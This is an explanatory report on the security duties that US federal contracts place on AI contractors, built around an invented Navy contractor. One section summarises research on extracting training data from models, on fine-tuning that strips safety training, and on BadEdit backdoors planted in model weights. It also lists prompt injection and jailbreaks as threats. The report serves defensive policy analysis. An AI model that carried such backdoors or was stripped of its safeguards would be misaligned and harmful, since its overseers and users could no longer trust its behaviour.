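# Security Obligations for AI Models, Training Environments, Simulators and Inference Services under US Federal Contracts

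## How security rules become part of a federal contract

A company that builds, trains, stores or runs artificial intelligence (AI) for the United States government takes on most of its security duties through its contract. Agencies put standard clauses in each contract that require the contractor to meet technical standards, which the government wrote with ordinary computer systems in mind. No general federal statute specifies how AI contractors must protect their models.

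The security clauses come from two rulebooks. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) covers purchases by nearly every federal agency, and the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds clauses for contracts with the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. Hardly any of this text mentions AI, so a contractor has to understand the parts of an AI system well enough to work out for itself which ones hold protected information.

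### A model and an invented contract

A model is a program whose behavior depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. During training, software sets the weights by feeding the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly, millions of times. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they don't lose weeks of computing in a crash. A model repository holds the weights, checkpoints, code and version records. Someone who copies the finished weights and the model's code can run the model without repeating the training.

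Inference is running a trained model on new input, and an inference service is a system that does this on request for users or other software. Some models train in a simulator, a program that imitates the setting where the model will work. Mission data is the government data used to train, test, prompt or operate a model, and the outputs the model produces from that data.

Suppose the Navy hires Pellworth Systems, an invented company, to build a model that plans patrol routes for uncrewed boats. Pellworth starts from a model it already sells to shipping firms. The Navy provides sonar recordings and logs of past patrols, and Pellworth trains the model further, first on this data and then in a simulated harbor. One subcontractor labels the sonar recordings and another builds the simulator. Once the model works, Pellworth will run it as an inference service for Navy planners.

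### What the agency has to identify

The Navy office that wants the route planner (the "requiring activity" in procurement terms) must first decide what information Pellworth will see or produce, and how sensitive it is.

Federal contract information, or FCI, is the broadest and least sensitive category. It covers non-public information that the government provides, or that a contractor generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service. The Department of War's page on its contractor checks excludes material the government has published and simple payment data from this definition. Routine documents such as Pellworth's delivery schedule and progress reports are FCI, so practically every contractor has some.

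Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires an agency to protect. The National Archives keeps a registry of CUI categories. The most important category for defense work is controlled technical information, which is technical information with a military or space application and limits on who may receive it. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) lists data sets, source code and executable code among its examples of technical information, but does not list model weights.

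Classified information is the third category. An official has determined, under an executive order, that its release would damage national security.

Defense contracts add the term "covered defense information", which is roughly CUI with a connection to the contract. Under the Department of War's definition, information can qualify if the department marks or otherwise identifies it in the contract and provides it to the contractor, or if the contractor collects, develops or stores it in the course of the work. The second case is difficult for an AI company because a training run continually produces new files, with no department official there to mark them.

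Contractors have complained about this first step for years. *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) calls it a persistent problem that contractors do not know what they must protect or who is responsible for identifying it. In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026), an industry source says that many contractors cannot say exactly what CUI is "despite their best efforts", and that agencies do not always mark it clearly. These complaints come from the side that pays for compliance, but they are easy to believe. Every later step depends on the identification, and the office that makes it does not bear the consequences of its mistakes.

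### Which clauses go in

The contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, adds the security clauses to the contract. Under subpart 4.19 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the officer must include the basic safeguarding clause, FAR 52.204-21, whenever a contractor or a subcontractor at any tier *may* have federal contract information (FCI) in its information system.

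The Department of War has its officers insert its main security clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, in all solicitations and contracts except those solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, meaning goods the public can buy in the same form. The clause's main safeguarding duties start only when covered defense information reaches one of Pellworth's systems, so Pellworth can learn very little from finding the clause in a contract. A company can have the clause in its contracts for years without having to do much under it.

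The off-the-shelf exception may apply when an agency buys a model exactly as the public gets it. It does not apply to Pellworth, because the Navy is paying for changes to the model and supplying the data for them.

The duties run along four tracks, and one contract can carry all of them.

| Track | Trigger | Main clause or rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCI | A contractor's or subcontractor's system may hold FCI | FAR 52.204-21 (52.240-93 in new solicitations since February 2026) | 15 requirements in the clause |
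| CUI in defense contracts | Covered defense information on a contractor's own unclassified system | DFARS 252.204-7012 | NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, with 110 requirements |
| Systems operated on an agency's behalf | The contractor runs a system, or handles federal information, for the agency | FISMA, through the statement of work and agency clauses | NIST SP 800-53 and an authorization to operate; stricter rules for national security systems |
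| Classified work | The contractor needs access to classified information | 32 CFR Part 117 | Part 117 and the contract's DD Form 254 |

### From the clause to the standard

The FCI clause lists its 15 requirements in its own text. They are basic practices that a competent office follows anyway, such as giving accounts only to authorized users, checking their identity, wiping disks before disposal, escorting visitors and keeping malware protection up to date. None of them requires encryption, so a company could meet all 15 and still keep valuable model weights unencrypted on a shared drive.

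DFARS 252.204-7012 requires contractors to report cyber incidents and provide "adequate security". It incorporates the detailed security requirements by reference from SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST derived SP 800-171 from SP 800-53, the much larger catalog that agencies use for their own systems, and kept mainly the requirements that protect confidentiality. That focus suits drawings and reports better than AI models, because someone who alters training data or weights can do harm without stealing anything.

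As codified, the clause requires contractors to follow the revision in force when the agency issues its solicitation. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, and it would have applied to new defense contracts, but the Pentagon issued a deviation that same month to hold contractors to Revision 2. The July 2026 memorandum from the Department of War still names Revision 2 as the baseline. That memorandum also implemented the suspension of the next phase of CMMC, the Pentagon's program for checking contractors, but the Department of War notes on its program page that the duty to protect information under 252.204-7012 remains.

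Pellworth next has to decide where the standard applies. The system boundary encloses the machines, software, people and connections that one set of security requirements covers. SP 800-171 applies to components that process, store or transmit CUI and to those that protect such components, so the boundary can include a login server that holds no sonar recordings. If Pellworth puts the Navy's recordings on its ordinary company network, all 110 requirements apply to that network. If it builds a separate training cluster with its own storage and accounts, most of the company stays outside the boundary.

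Deciding which systems fall within the scope of the CUI requirements is usually the most expensive decision a contractor makes, and it can depend on small technical details. Under the FAR Council's proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), an engineer's laptop would be out of scope if it only displayed a remote desktop and passed nothing but keyboard, video and mouse signals, but it would be in scope if it held a downloaded folder of patrol logs.

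### Systems that a contractor runs for the agency

So far Pellworth has been protecting government information on its own machines while it builds a product. With the inference service, however, it processes the Navy's information for the Navy. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes agency heads responsible for the security of systems that contractors operate on the agency's behalf, much as if the agency ran them itself.

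The two situations can be hard to tell apart. Under the FAR Council's draft, a contractor would be acting on an agency's behalf when it runs a system or keeps information for the purpose of processing, storing or transmitting federal information, and this is not incidental to providing a product or service. Pellworth's training cluster seems incidental to delivering a model, while answering planners' queries seems to be the purpose of the contract. A lawyer could still argue that the queries are incidental to a software service, so it is better for the parties to settle the question in the contract before anyone buys hardware.

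The requiring activity writes FISMA security requirements into the statement of work, and agencies add their own clauses. The other duties, by contrast, each come through one standard clause. The FAR Council now proposes to delete an older clause, FAR 52.239-1 on privacy and security safeguards, partly because agencies use it inconsistently.

The standard is SP 800-53, which covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. The agency first rates how much harm a failure would do. It selects controls to match, Pellworth puts them in place within the system boundary, and an assessor tests them. A senior official then reads the results, weighs the weaknesses that remain and decides whether the government will accept the risk. That decision is the authorization to operate. Nothing equivalent exists for Pellworth's own training cluster, where the company can start work on its own judgment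 that it meets SP 800-171. Without the official's signature the inference service stays off. (Cloud services follow a variant of this process, with FedRAMP authorizations and Pentagon impact levels.)

Some of these systems are also national security systems, which face stricter rules. The statutory definition, which the Department of War repeats, covers systems whose function involves intelligence, cryptology for national security, command and control of forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, though payroll, logistics and similar routine systems do not count under this mission test. The definition expressly includes systems that a contractor operates for an agency. Pellworth's tool might fall outside the definition if it only suggests patrol routes to a planner, but a software update that made it send the routes straight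 to the boats would probably bring it within the definition.

### Classified work

If the Navy later wants to train on classified sensor tracks, Pellworth enters the oldest of the four tracks. The contracting officer checks whether each proposed solicitation requires access to classified information and, if so, approves a DD Form 254, the Contract Security Classification Specification. The form states the level of classified information the contractor may access and where it may do the work. The general rules, in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (32 CFR Part 117), require a facility clearance for the company, personal clearances for its staff, and government authorization for any computer system that handles the material.

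A classified training run therefore needs its own cluster and cleared staff. Pellworth cannot bring its existing cluster up to the required level by adding a few controls, and engineers without clearances cannot help when the run fails.

### How duties reach subcontractors

The Navy has no contract with the firm that labels the sonar recordings. The security rules in the Navy's contract apply to that firm through flow-down, the prime contractor's duty to include a clause in its subcontracts. Pellworth must include 252.204-7012 if the subcontractor's work will involve covered defense information, and the FCI clause if FCI may reach the subcontractor's systems. The subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers.

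The clauses that flow down to a subcontractor depend on the information it handles, and Pellworth has some control over what it shares. The labeling firm needs real recordings, so it must meet SP 800-171. The simulator builder, a ten-person studio, may need only public harbor charts and a description of the software interface, in which case the FCI clause may be the only one that applies. If Pellworth sends it the patrol logs as a convenience, the studio must meet the 110 security requirements in SP 800-171. Small AI suppliers tend to discover such obligations late, often when a prime contractor sends them a form to ask whether they comply.

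### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

These clauses currently have more than one set of numbers. In April 2025 an executive order directed the government to cut the FAR back to what statute or sound procurement requires. The FAR Council first issued model class deviations, which are permissions to depart from the codified text across a whole class of contracts, and agencies have been buying under the replacement text ever since. The Council began formal rulemaking in 2026, so the codified FAR, the deviation text and the proposed text now all exist at once.

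The new FAR Part 40 puts classified information and the basic safeguarding of contractor systems in a single subpart, according to the official *FAR Overhaul* page. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* reports that the safeguarding clause changed from 52.204-21 to 52.240-93, which entered new solicitations on February 1, 2026 with the same title and the same 15 requirements. DFARS 252.204-7012 kept its number. The Pentagon has kept revising its own deviation, and Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* describes a third revision from September 2026, whose changes concern Chinese military companies, drones, personal data and some cross-references.

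The FAR Council's proposed rule would replace FCI with "covered Federal information", under a clause numbered 52.240-5. The new definition would drop the test of whether the government intended to release information. Information would instead stay protected until the government had published it or marked it for release. The definition also excludes CUI and classified information, which would end an overlap between the tracks.

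The larger proposal is 52.240-7, a CUI clause for the whole government. Civilian agencies have had no common clause and have relied on their own instructions. JD Supra's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems* describes one example, a guide from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency. The FAR Council first proposed a common clause in January 2025 and added a revised version to the overhaul in June 2026.

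Under the draft, the requiring activity would fill in a standard form that lists the CUI in the contract. The clause would apply only if the form was marked "Yes", and contractors would have to safeguard only the CUI listed on it. The Pentagon instead puts its clause in almost every contract and leaves contractors to work out whether they have anything to protect. If CUI turned up later, the agency would either retrieve it or amend the contract and consider paying the contractor more. The FAR Council also added an exception for information a contractor creates or possesses when no law, regulation or government-wide policy specifically requires the contractor to control it, which could matter for an AI company's own model weights.

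The form is an improvement, but the same offices that now fail to mark documents would fill it in. Contractors would also have to report material that appears to be unmarked CUI. EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, asked the Council to provide objective indicators of when the evidence is clear enough to require a report, and to fix the version of SP 800-171 that applies to each award.

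That second request matters because the draft clause uses Revision 3, which, as Crowell & Moring's *Last Call* points out, differs significantly from the Revision 2 that the Pentagon applies. Many requirements in Revision 3 have blanks for an agency to fill in, such as how often to review accounts. The FAR Council wants one set of values across government and has borrowed the Pentagon's, which suggests that the Pentagon expects to move to Revision 3 too. Until it does, a company with both civilian and defense customers could have to satisfy both revisions.

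None of this is binding yet. The rule was still pending when Starks reported on it in October 2026. Procurement lawyers thought it could be issued by the end of the year, though a safer estimate was before the end of President Trump's term.

### From cleared staff to information systems

The older rules relied on cleared people, cleared buildings and locked containers, which was reasonable when secrets were kept on paper. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance, and therefore his job, without a chance to confront his accusers. The Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorized such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 by issuing Executive Order 10865, "Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry". In 1993, Executive Order 12829 built on that order by establishing the National Industrial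 Security Program.

Unclassified but sensitive material had no comparable system. Agencies invented their own labels, such as "for official use only", and the resulting confusion led President Obama to order a single program for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) in 2010.

The shift to information systems happened in stages. The first version of FISMA, in 2002, covered systems that contractors ran for agencies. Rules for contractors' own networks came later. In 2013 DoD issued the first version of 252.204-7012, which covered only technical information. It later widened the clause and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement SP 800-171. DoD, GSA, and NASA proposed basic safeguards for the rest of the government in 2012 and made them final in 2016. Their rule applied to the system that holds contract information, so a contractor no longer had to sort its files one by one to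 know which machines to secure.

The same rules apply to AI companies with federal contracts. They cover protected information on any machine that holds it, and they were in place before anyone in procurement had reason to ask whether model weights count as protected information. Congress has since named weights explicitly in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026.

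## Why the rules cover weights, pipelines and services

Suppose that after the patrol-route planner, the Navy awards Pellworth a larger contract for a model that helps analysts search drone imagery. Pellworth licenses a commercial model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) from a bigger AI developer. Pellworth trains the model further on drone images and captions that the Navy has marked CUI. It then tests the adapted model in a simulator that holds classified data on foreign air defenses, and serves the finished model to Navy analysts from a commercial cloud.

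According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, the Army analyzes satellite imagery and drone footage with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the Army.

The existing rules are easy to apply to the drone images and the air-defense data, which are government information in a familiar form. They are hard to apply to model weights, because most clauses in Pellworth's contract protect information that the government provides or that Pellworth produces for it, and a file of 100 billion numbers does not obviously contain any such information.

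### What can go wrong with a file of weights

A model's weights can reveal its training data. Training optimizes a model to predict its examples well, which can lead it to memorize them, especially those that appear many times. The weights contain no list of the memorized material, so extracting it requires running the model with prompts that draw it out.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) extracted training data from OpenAI's ChatGPT. They asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced long passages from its training data, which the researchers confirmed by finding exact matches in a huge collection of internet text. About $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 different passages. The researchers had no access to the weights. Someone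 who stole the weights could make as many attempts as their hardware allowed, with no provider watching, and could see the probability the model assigned to each word, which helps to separate memorized text from invented text.

Images are harder to recover. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues (2023) picked 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in the training set of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and generated 500 new images from the caption of each. They found only about a hundred near-copies, even though they had chosen pictures that were likely to leak. Pellworth's model is also a different kind of system, which takes in images and produces text. A thief would probably find it easier to extract the captions, place names and coordinates that the Navy supplied with the images. Although Pellworth therefore can't treat the adapted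 weights as a folder of drone photographs, it also can't honestly certify that they contain no Navy information.

A thief may want the model rather than its training data. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief could also easily remove any limits that the developer trained into it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, retrained a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta on one graphics processor for less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Another risk for the Navy is that a foreign navy with a copy of the imagery model could photograph its own ships under different paint and netting until it found a pattern that the model missed.

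Sabotage is the hardest of these problems to notice. Li, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, altered a small part of the weights of two older language models so that a chosen trigger in the input produced the answer the attacker wanted. They needed only 15 sample texts. The trigger worked up to 100% of the time, the models performed about as well as before on ordinary input, and the hidden behavior survived further training. The models had at most six billion parameters, so the result doesn't settle how easily someone could do the same to a model the size of Pellworth's. But it does show why inspection is so little help. A reviewer can read a changed line of ordinary software, whereas a changed weight is one number among billions and means nothing by itself. Comparing the file with a trusted copy will reveal that somebody changed it. It won't reveal what the change does, and it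 is useless if the trusted copy was already bad. (Attackers can also plant hidden behavior by poisoning the training data.)

These risks extend beyond the weights file. Someone who controls the training pipeline can alter the weights during training, and someone who controls the inference service can swap the model, read the analysts' questions or change the answers.

### Three legal routes to an AI asset

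Security duties apply to one of Pellworth's assets if it contains protected information, belongs to a system that runs on the government's behalf, or is named in a law. The first condition triggers the clauses on FCI, CUI and classified information, and the second triggers FISMA. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 names weights and several other parts of an AI system, but it puts no duties on contractors until the Pentagon writes them.

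An asset can fall under more than one of these at once, as the contract shows.

| Asset | Duty today | Position under Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone images and captions | CUI rules | Covered, as development data |
| Commercial weights as licensed | None because of their content | Arguable |
| Adapted weights and checkpoints | CUI rules, if the weights hold CUI | Covered |
| Training code and methods | CUI rules for the machines that handle the images, and for the code if it is itself CUI | Covered |
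| Simulator with air-defense data | Classified rules | Probably covered, at least as evaluation software |
| Inference service and the weights loaded in it | FISMA, with an authorization to operate | Covered, as part of the acquired system |
| Analysts' prompts and the answers | FISMA, plus the rules for whatever the text contains | Unclear, unless Pellworth trains on them |

The entry for adapted weights is conditional because nobody has settled in general whether weights trained on CUI are themselves CUI, and the Pentagon's examples of technical information don't include weights. Pellworth could argue that training turns the images into something new. The extraction studies make that argument risky, though they don't establish that every model trained on CUI contains CUI. The sensible course is to ask the Navy for a written decision and protect the adapted weights as CUI until it arrives.

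The answer also depends on how Pellworth trains the model. Engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter, that the software applies when the model runs. An adapter 1% the size of Pellworth's model would be a two-gigabyte file. That file would contain all the influence of the Navy's images, and the 200 gigabytes of original weights would be identical to what the developer ships to its commercial customers. If Pellworth instead adjusts all the weights, it gets a single file that it cannot divide into a Navy part and a commercial part.

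The inference service may also be a national security system, because interpreting drone imagery can be intelligence work. In that case the stricter rules would apply even though the images are unclassified. The Navy has to decide whether the service qualifies before Pellworth chooses a cloud.

### Section 1513 of the defense authorization act

President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls Section 1513 "an important first". The section requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI, and then to make its contractors follow the framework's best practices.

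Section 1513 covers any AI or machine learning system that the Pentagon acquires, together with "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies, lists source code, weights, details of methods and algorithms, development data, and software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. These components are covered even if they contain no government information, whereas under the CUI rules Pellworth has to check whether each file contains any Navy information.

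The section does not define "acquired". Buying a finished model clearly counts. It is less certain that paying per query for a model that stays on the vendor's servers does, but Congress included companies that only host covered AI technology, and it would have had little reason to do so if it meant only models delivered to the Pentagon.

The duties will fall on a "covered entity", which is one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI technology under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. "Other agreement" includes the deals outside the normal procurement rules that the Pentagon often uses for new technology. Read literally, the definition leaves out subcontractors, because their agreements are with the prime contractor. The firm that captions drone images for Pellworth would have duties only if the Pentagon added a flow-down requirement.

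The framework must cover risks to and from the workforce, including insiders, and AI security training for staff. It must also address counterfeit parts and data poisoning in the supply chain, adversarial tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data, and include practices such as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The Pentagon must also evaluate commercial products that monitor AI systems. Much of this list concerns people and suppliers, which is reasonable because an engineer with legitimate access can copy weights without breaking into a system.

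Section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk that would follow if someone stole the technology or tampered with it, and it treats the two threats equally. Pellworth would therefore need to consider what a hostile navy could do by stealing the model or tampering with it. The CUI rules do not vary with risk in this way. Under SP 800-171, a company faces the same requirements whether its CUI is a parts list or the training set for a targeting system.

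The Pentagon must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on documents such as NIST's SP 800 series and build the framework as an extension of its existing programs, including CMMC. This spares contractors a wholly separate regime, but it ties the framework to a program under review. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that when the Pentagon suspended CMMC's next phase in July 2026, it also began a review to reduce the burden on companies. CMMC is hard to extend while the Pentagon is deciding how much of it to keep.

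The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, those of greatest interest to attackers. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", and the word "similar" gives the Pentagon some discretion. The Pentagon must find a way to reach that level of protection on a company's own premises, but the section doesn't make the company's model repository a national security system, which would bring in a separate set of rules and officials.

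Whether a system belongs in this tier depends on how capable it is and who wants it, rather than on how sensitive its data is. A general model trained entirely on public text could be in the top tier, while a modest model trained on CUI could be well below it. To the extent feasible, the Pentagon must also design the additional requirements for all of its software, with AI-specific parts where necessary, evidently because Congress did not want a separate security regime for AI.

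The Pentagon must amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to make covered entities follow the best practices, so a class deviation might be enough. The requirements must be narrowly tailored, as far as practicable, to the technology a company handles and what the company does with it. A firm that only stores encrypted checkpoints for Pellworth should have fewer duties than Pellworth, which trains and runs the model.

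**Costs and benefits.** When the Pentagon writes these requirements, it must consider their costs and benefits to itself and to the country's security and technological leadership. In particular, it must weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. *The NDAA*, a commentary on AI provisions in defense legislation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), contrasts this duty with Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, which says "speed wins" and holds that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The commentary predicts that the Pentagon will favor speed and says Congress may have to press for a rigorous analysis. That seems right, because a security rule causes delays and expenses immediately, while the thefts it prevents are hard to see.

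Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contractor rules. The framework must contain a plan with timelines and milestones, but the Pentagon sets those itself. The section's only fixed deadline was for a status update to the congressional defense committees, due within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring point to CMMC as the precedent. It began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and took years to come into effect, and many contractors were still unprepared when it did.

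### Documents that should exist by now

No public copy of the June status update had appeared by early December 2026. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because Section 1513 requires it only to send the update to congressional committees, not to publish it. Either way, a contractor like Pellworth can't use the update in its planning.

A neighboring provision, Section 1512, deals with the Pentagon's own house. It required a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI within the same 180 days. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the threats that the policy must address, and they are more technical than the list in Section 1513:

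- model serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model, so that it runs when a user loads the file;
- model tampering and data leakage;
- prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains instructions planted by an attacker;
- model extraction, which means copying a model's abilities or weights by querying it;
- jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions;
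- supply chain attacks.

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems against corruption and unauthorized manipulation. The Pentagon had to send Congress a report by August 31, 2026 on how well its current practices work. The report had to assess the risks from unauthorized AI software and foreign models, the gaps in the Pentagon's defenses, and any new powers or money it needs. Three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner described the report as still to come. Neither the policy nor the report was publicly available by early December.

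Section 1512 places its duties on the Secretary of Defense, so the policy would affect Pellworth indirectly, through the Navy's requirements in later contracts. The report may eventually matter more, because the Pentagon is supposed to use it to identify gaps in its current rules.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems across the "AI technology stack", from design through deployment. The stack includes chips, servers, data center storage, cloud services, networks, data pipelines and labeling systems, the models themselves, their security measures, and the applications built on them. This definition covers nearly everything in Pellworth's contract, including the captioning firm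 that Section 1513 seems to leave out.

A definition in a memorandum doesn't impose a duty by itself. The memorandum's operative order requires the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with other departments on guidance that "establishes baseline AI security practices" for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work. They had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit it for review within the government before publication. No baseline had been published by early December, though a draft may be under review. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, but their announcement doesn't connect it with the memorandum.

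The baseline would bind agencies first. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's general policies, including restrictions on vendors' control over AI systems in military use, to become contract requirements. A contracting officer could write the baseline into Pellworth's statement of work well before the Pentagon finishes a rule under Section 1513.

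The DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* already helps owners of AI systems adapt standard security controls at every stage from acquisition to disposal. Section 6601 of the FY2026 defense act also directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But no contract clause obliges contractors to protect a model because of what it can do.

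These rules may change again, because defense acts often amend earlier ones and the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in December. Section numbers also restart each year. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, Section 1512 covers deploying AI models quickly and Section 1513 covers autonomous systems, so it's worth checking the year when someone cites either number.

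### The voluntary framework for frontier models

Three days before signing the memorandum, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order works quite differently from the contract rules, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern powerful models and national security.

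The order requires agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The Director of the NSA then decides which models are strong enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

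Section 1513 covers a model because the government is buying it, while the order applies whether or not there is a purchase. The order also has a different purpose, which is mainly to let the government find out what a model can do before others get it. It sets no standard for how developers protect their own weights, but it does call for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements on the early access. The most specific security terms in the framework therefore concern the period when the government has access to someone else's model.

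Pellworth's imagery model probably wouldn't qualify, because finding ships in photographs is not a cyber capability. The commercial model underneath might qualify, but its developer could decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies voluntary participation, overly narrow criteria and overly short reviews as sources of gaps in coverage. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

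The framework is voluntary, but some government action on frontier models is mandatory. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Pellworth would face no penalty under its Navy contract for declining to join the framework, and joining would not excuse it from any clause in that contract.

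### Commercial weights that have never touched government data

The commercial model that Pellworth licenses is the hard case. Its developer trained it before the Navy contract existed, on data unrelated to the Navy. If Pellworth uses an adapter, the original weights never change. Identical copies of the 200-gigabyte file then exist in several places, and the law treats them differently.

The developer keeps one copy of the model weights in its own repository. That copy holds no FCI or CUI and serves no agency, so neither the safeguarding clauses nor FISMA applies to it. Pellworth keeps another on its ordinary company network for its shipping customers, and they don't apply to that one either. A third copy is in the training cluster with the drone images. The CUI rules give it some protection, but only because the images are on the same machines. A fourth copy runs in the cloud as part of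 the inference service. Pellworth operates that system for the Navy, so the Navy's controls apply to the copy, including those against tampering.

Every copy of the model has the same capability, so a thief would target the one with the weakest protection. A saboteur would do best to alter the developer's copy before Pellworth downloads it. Further training might not remove the alteration, since the hidden behavior in *BadEdit* survived it, and training an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. The Navy could therefore run a well-secured service on a model that someone had compromised a year earlier on a network that no federal rule covered.

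Section 1513 could close part of this gap. The Pentagon is acquiring a system that includes the commercial weights, and the section's definition covers weights regardless of whose data trained them. The provision on the most capable systems supports this reading. Pellworth's model gets most of its capability from the commercial weights, and the adapter only applies that capability to drone images. If the section excluded the commercial weights, its strictest tier would not protect the component most worth stealing.

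There is a reasonable argument against applying the rule to a supplier's main research systems. The Navy is buying an imagery tool, and such a broad rule is hard to reconcile with the requirement for narrow tailoring. The definition also covers development data and details of the methods. If it applied to the commercial model, it would cover the developer's whole training set and its most valuable trade secrets, because one customer sold one product to the Navy. Without Pellworth's supplier, the strictest tier would still cover other important developers, since the Pentagon also buys directly from the largest ones. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) notes that in 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies.

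The wording on covered entities probably produces a compromise. The developer has no agreement with the Pentagon for this project, so the section would not bind it. Pellworth has one, and it stores and deploys the commercial weights, so it would have to protect its own copies and perhaps check where they came from. A developer that sells directly to the Pentagon would be a covered entity itself, and its original weights would be much harder to exclude. The Pentagon could reach the same compromise more cleanly by stating it in the rule.

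If anyone could download the commercial model, keeping Pellworth's copy secret would be pointless, but making sure that nobody had altered it would matter just as much. A proportional rule would drop the secrecy requirement and keep the one against tampering. SP 800-171 is poorly suited to making that distinction because it emphasizes confidentiality.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that starts with companies rather than files. It would apply to contractors whose AI deals with the Pentagon are worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, these companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights, certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate, and report a theft of weights within 72 hours. The Pentagon would have 180 days to issue the regulations, whereas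 Section 1513 has no such deadline. The bill is not law, and its $100 million threshold would probably exclude a company of Pellworth's size.

For now, the Navy can negotiate terms that cover the commercial weights. It could require Pellworth to record where the weights came from, verify each copy against the developer's original, and obtain security commitments from the developer in the license. Pellworth would want to raise this before it sets a price, because a large AI developer has little reason to change how it runs its repository for one small customer.

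## Protecting stored model weights

If the Navy has told Pellworth to treat the adapted weights as CUI, SP 800-171 applies to the repository that holds them. Pellworth also keeps the 200-gigabyte commercial model, the two-gigabyte adapter and the checkpoints it saved during training there. Every file goes through much the same steps from arrival to destruction.

In the table, "required" means SP 800-171 Revision 2 requires the control for CUI on Pellworth's own systems. "Recommended" means no standard clause requires the control on those systems. The Navy could still write a recommended control into the contract, or select it from SP 800-53 for the inference service.

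| Step | Control | Threat | Family | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Record the source and compare the file with the developer's original | A substituted or altered model | Supply chain risk management (800-53) | Recommended |
| Scanning | Scan incoming files for malicious code | Code that runs when someone loads the model | System and information integrity (800-171) | Required |
| Signing | Sign approved files and verify them before loading | Tampering after approval | System and information integrity (800-53) | Recommended |
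| Storage | Encrypt the weights and keep the keys elsewhere | A stolen disk or backup | System and communications protection (800-171) | Confidentiality required, normally through encryption |
| Access | Individual accounts, multifactor login, least privilege | Stolen passwords and needless access | Access control; identification and authentication (800-171) | Required |
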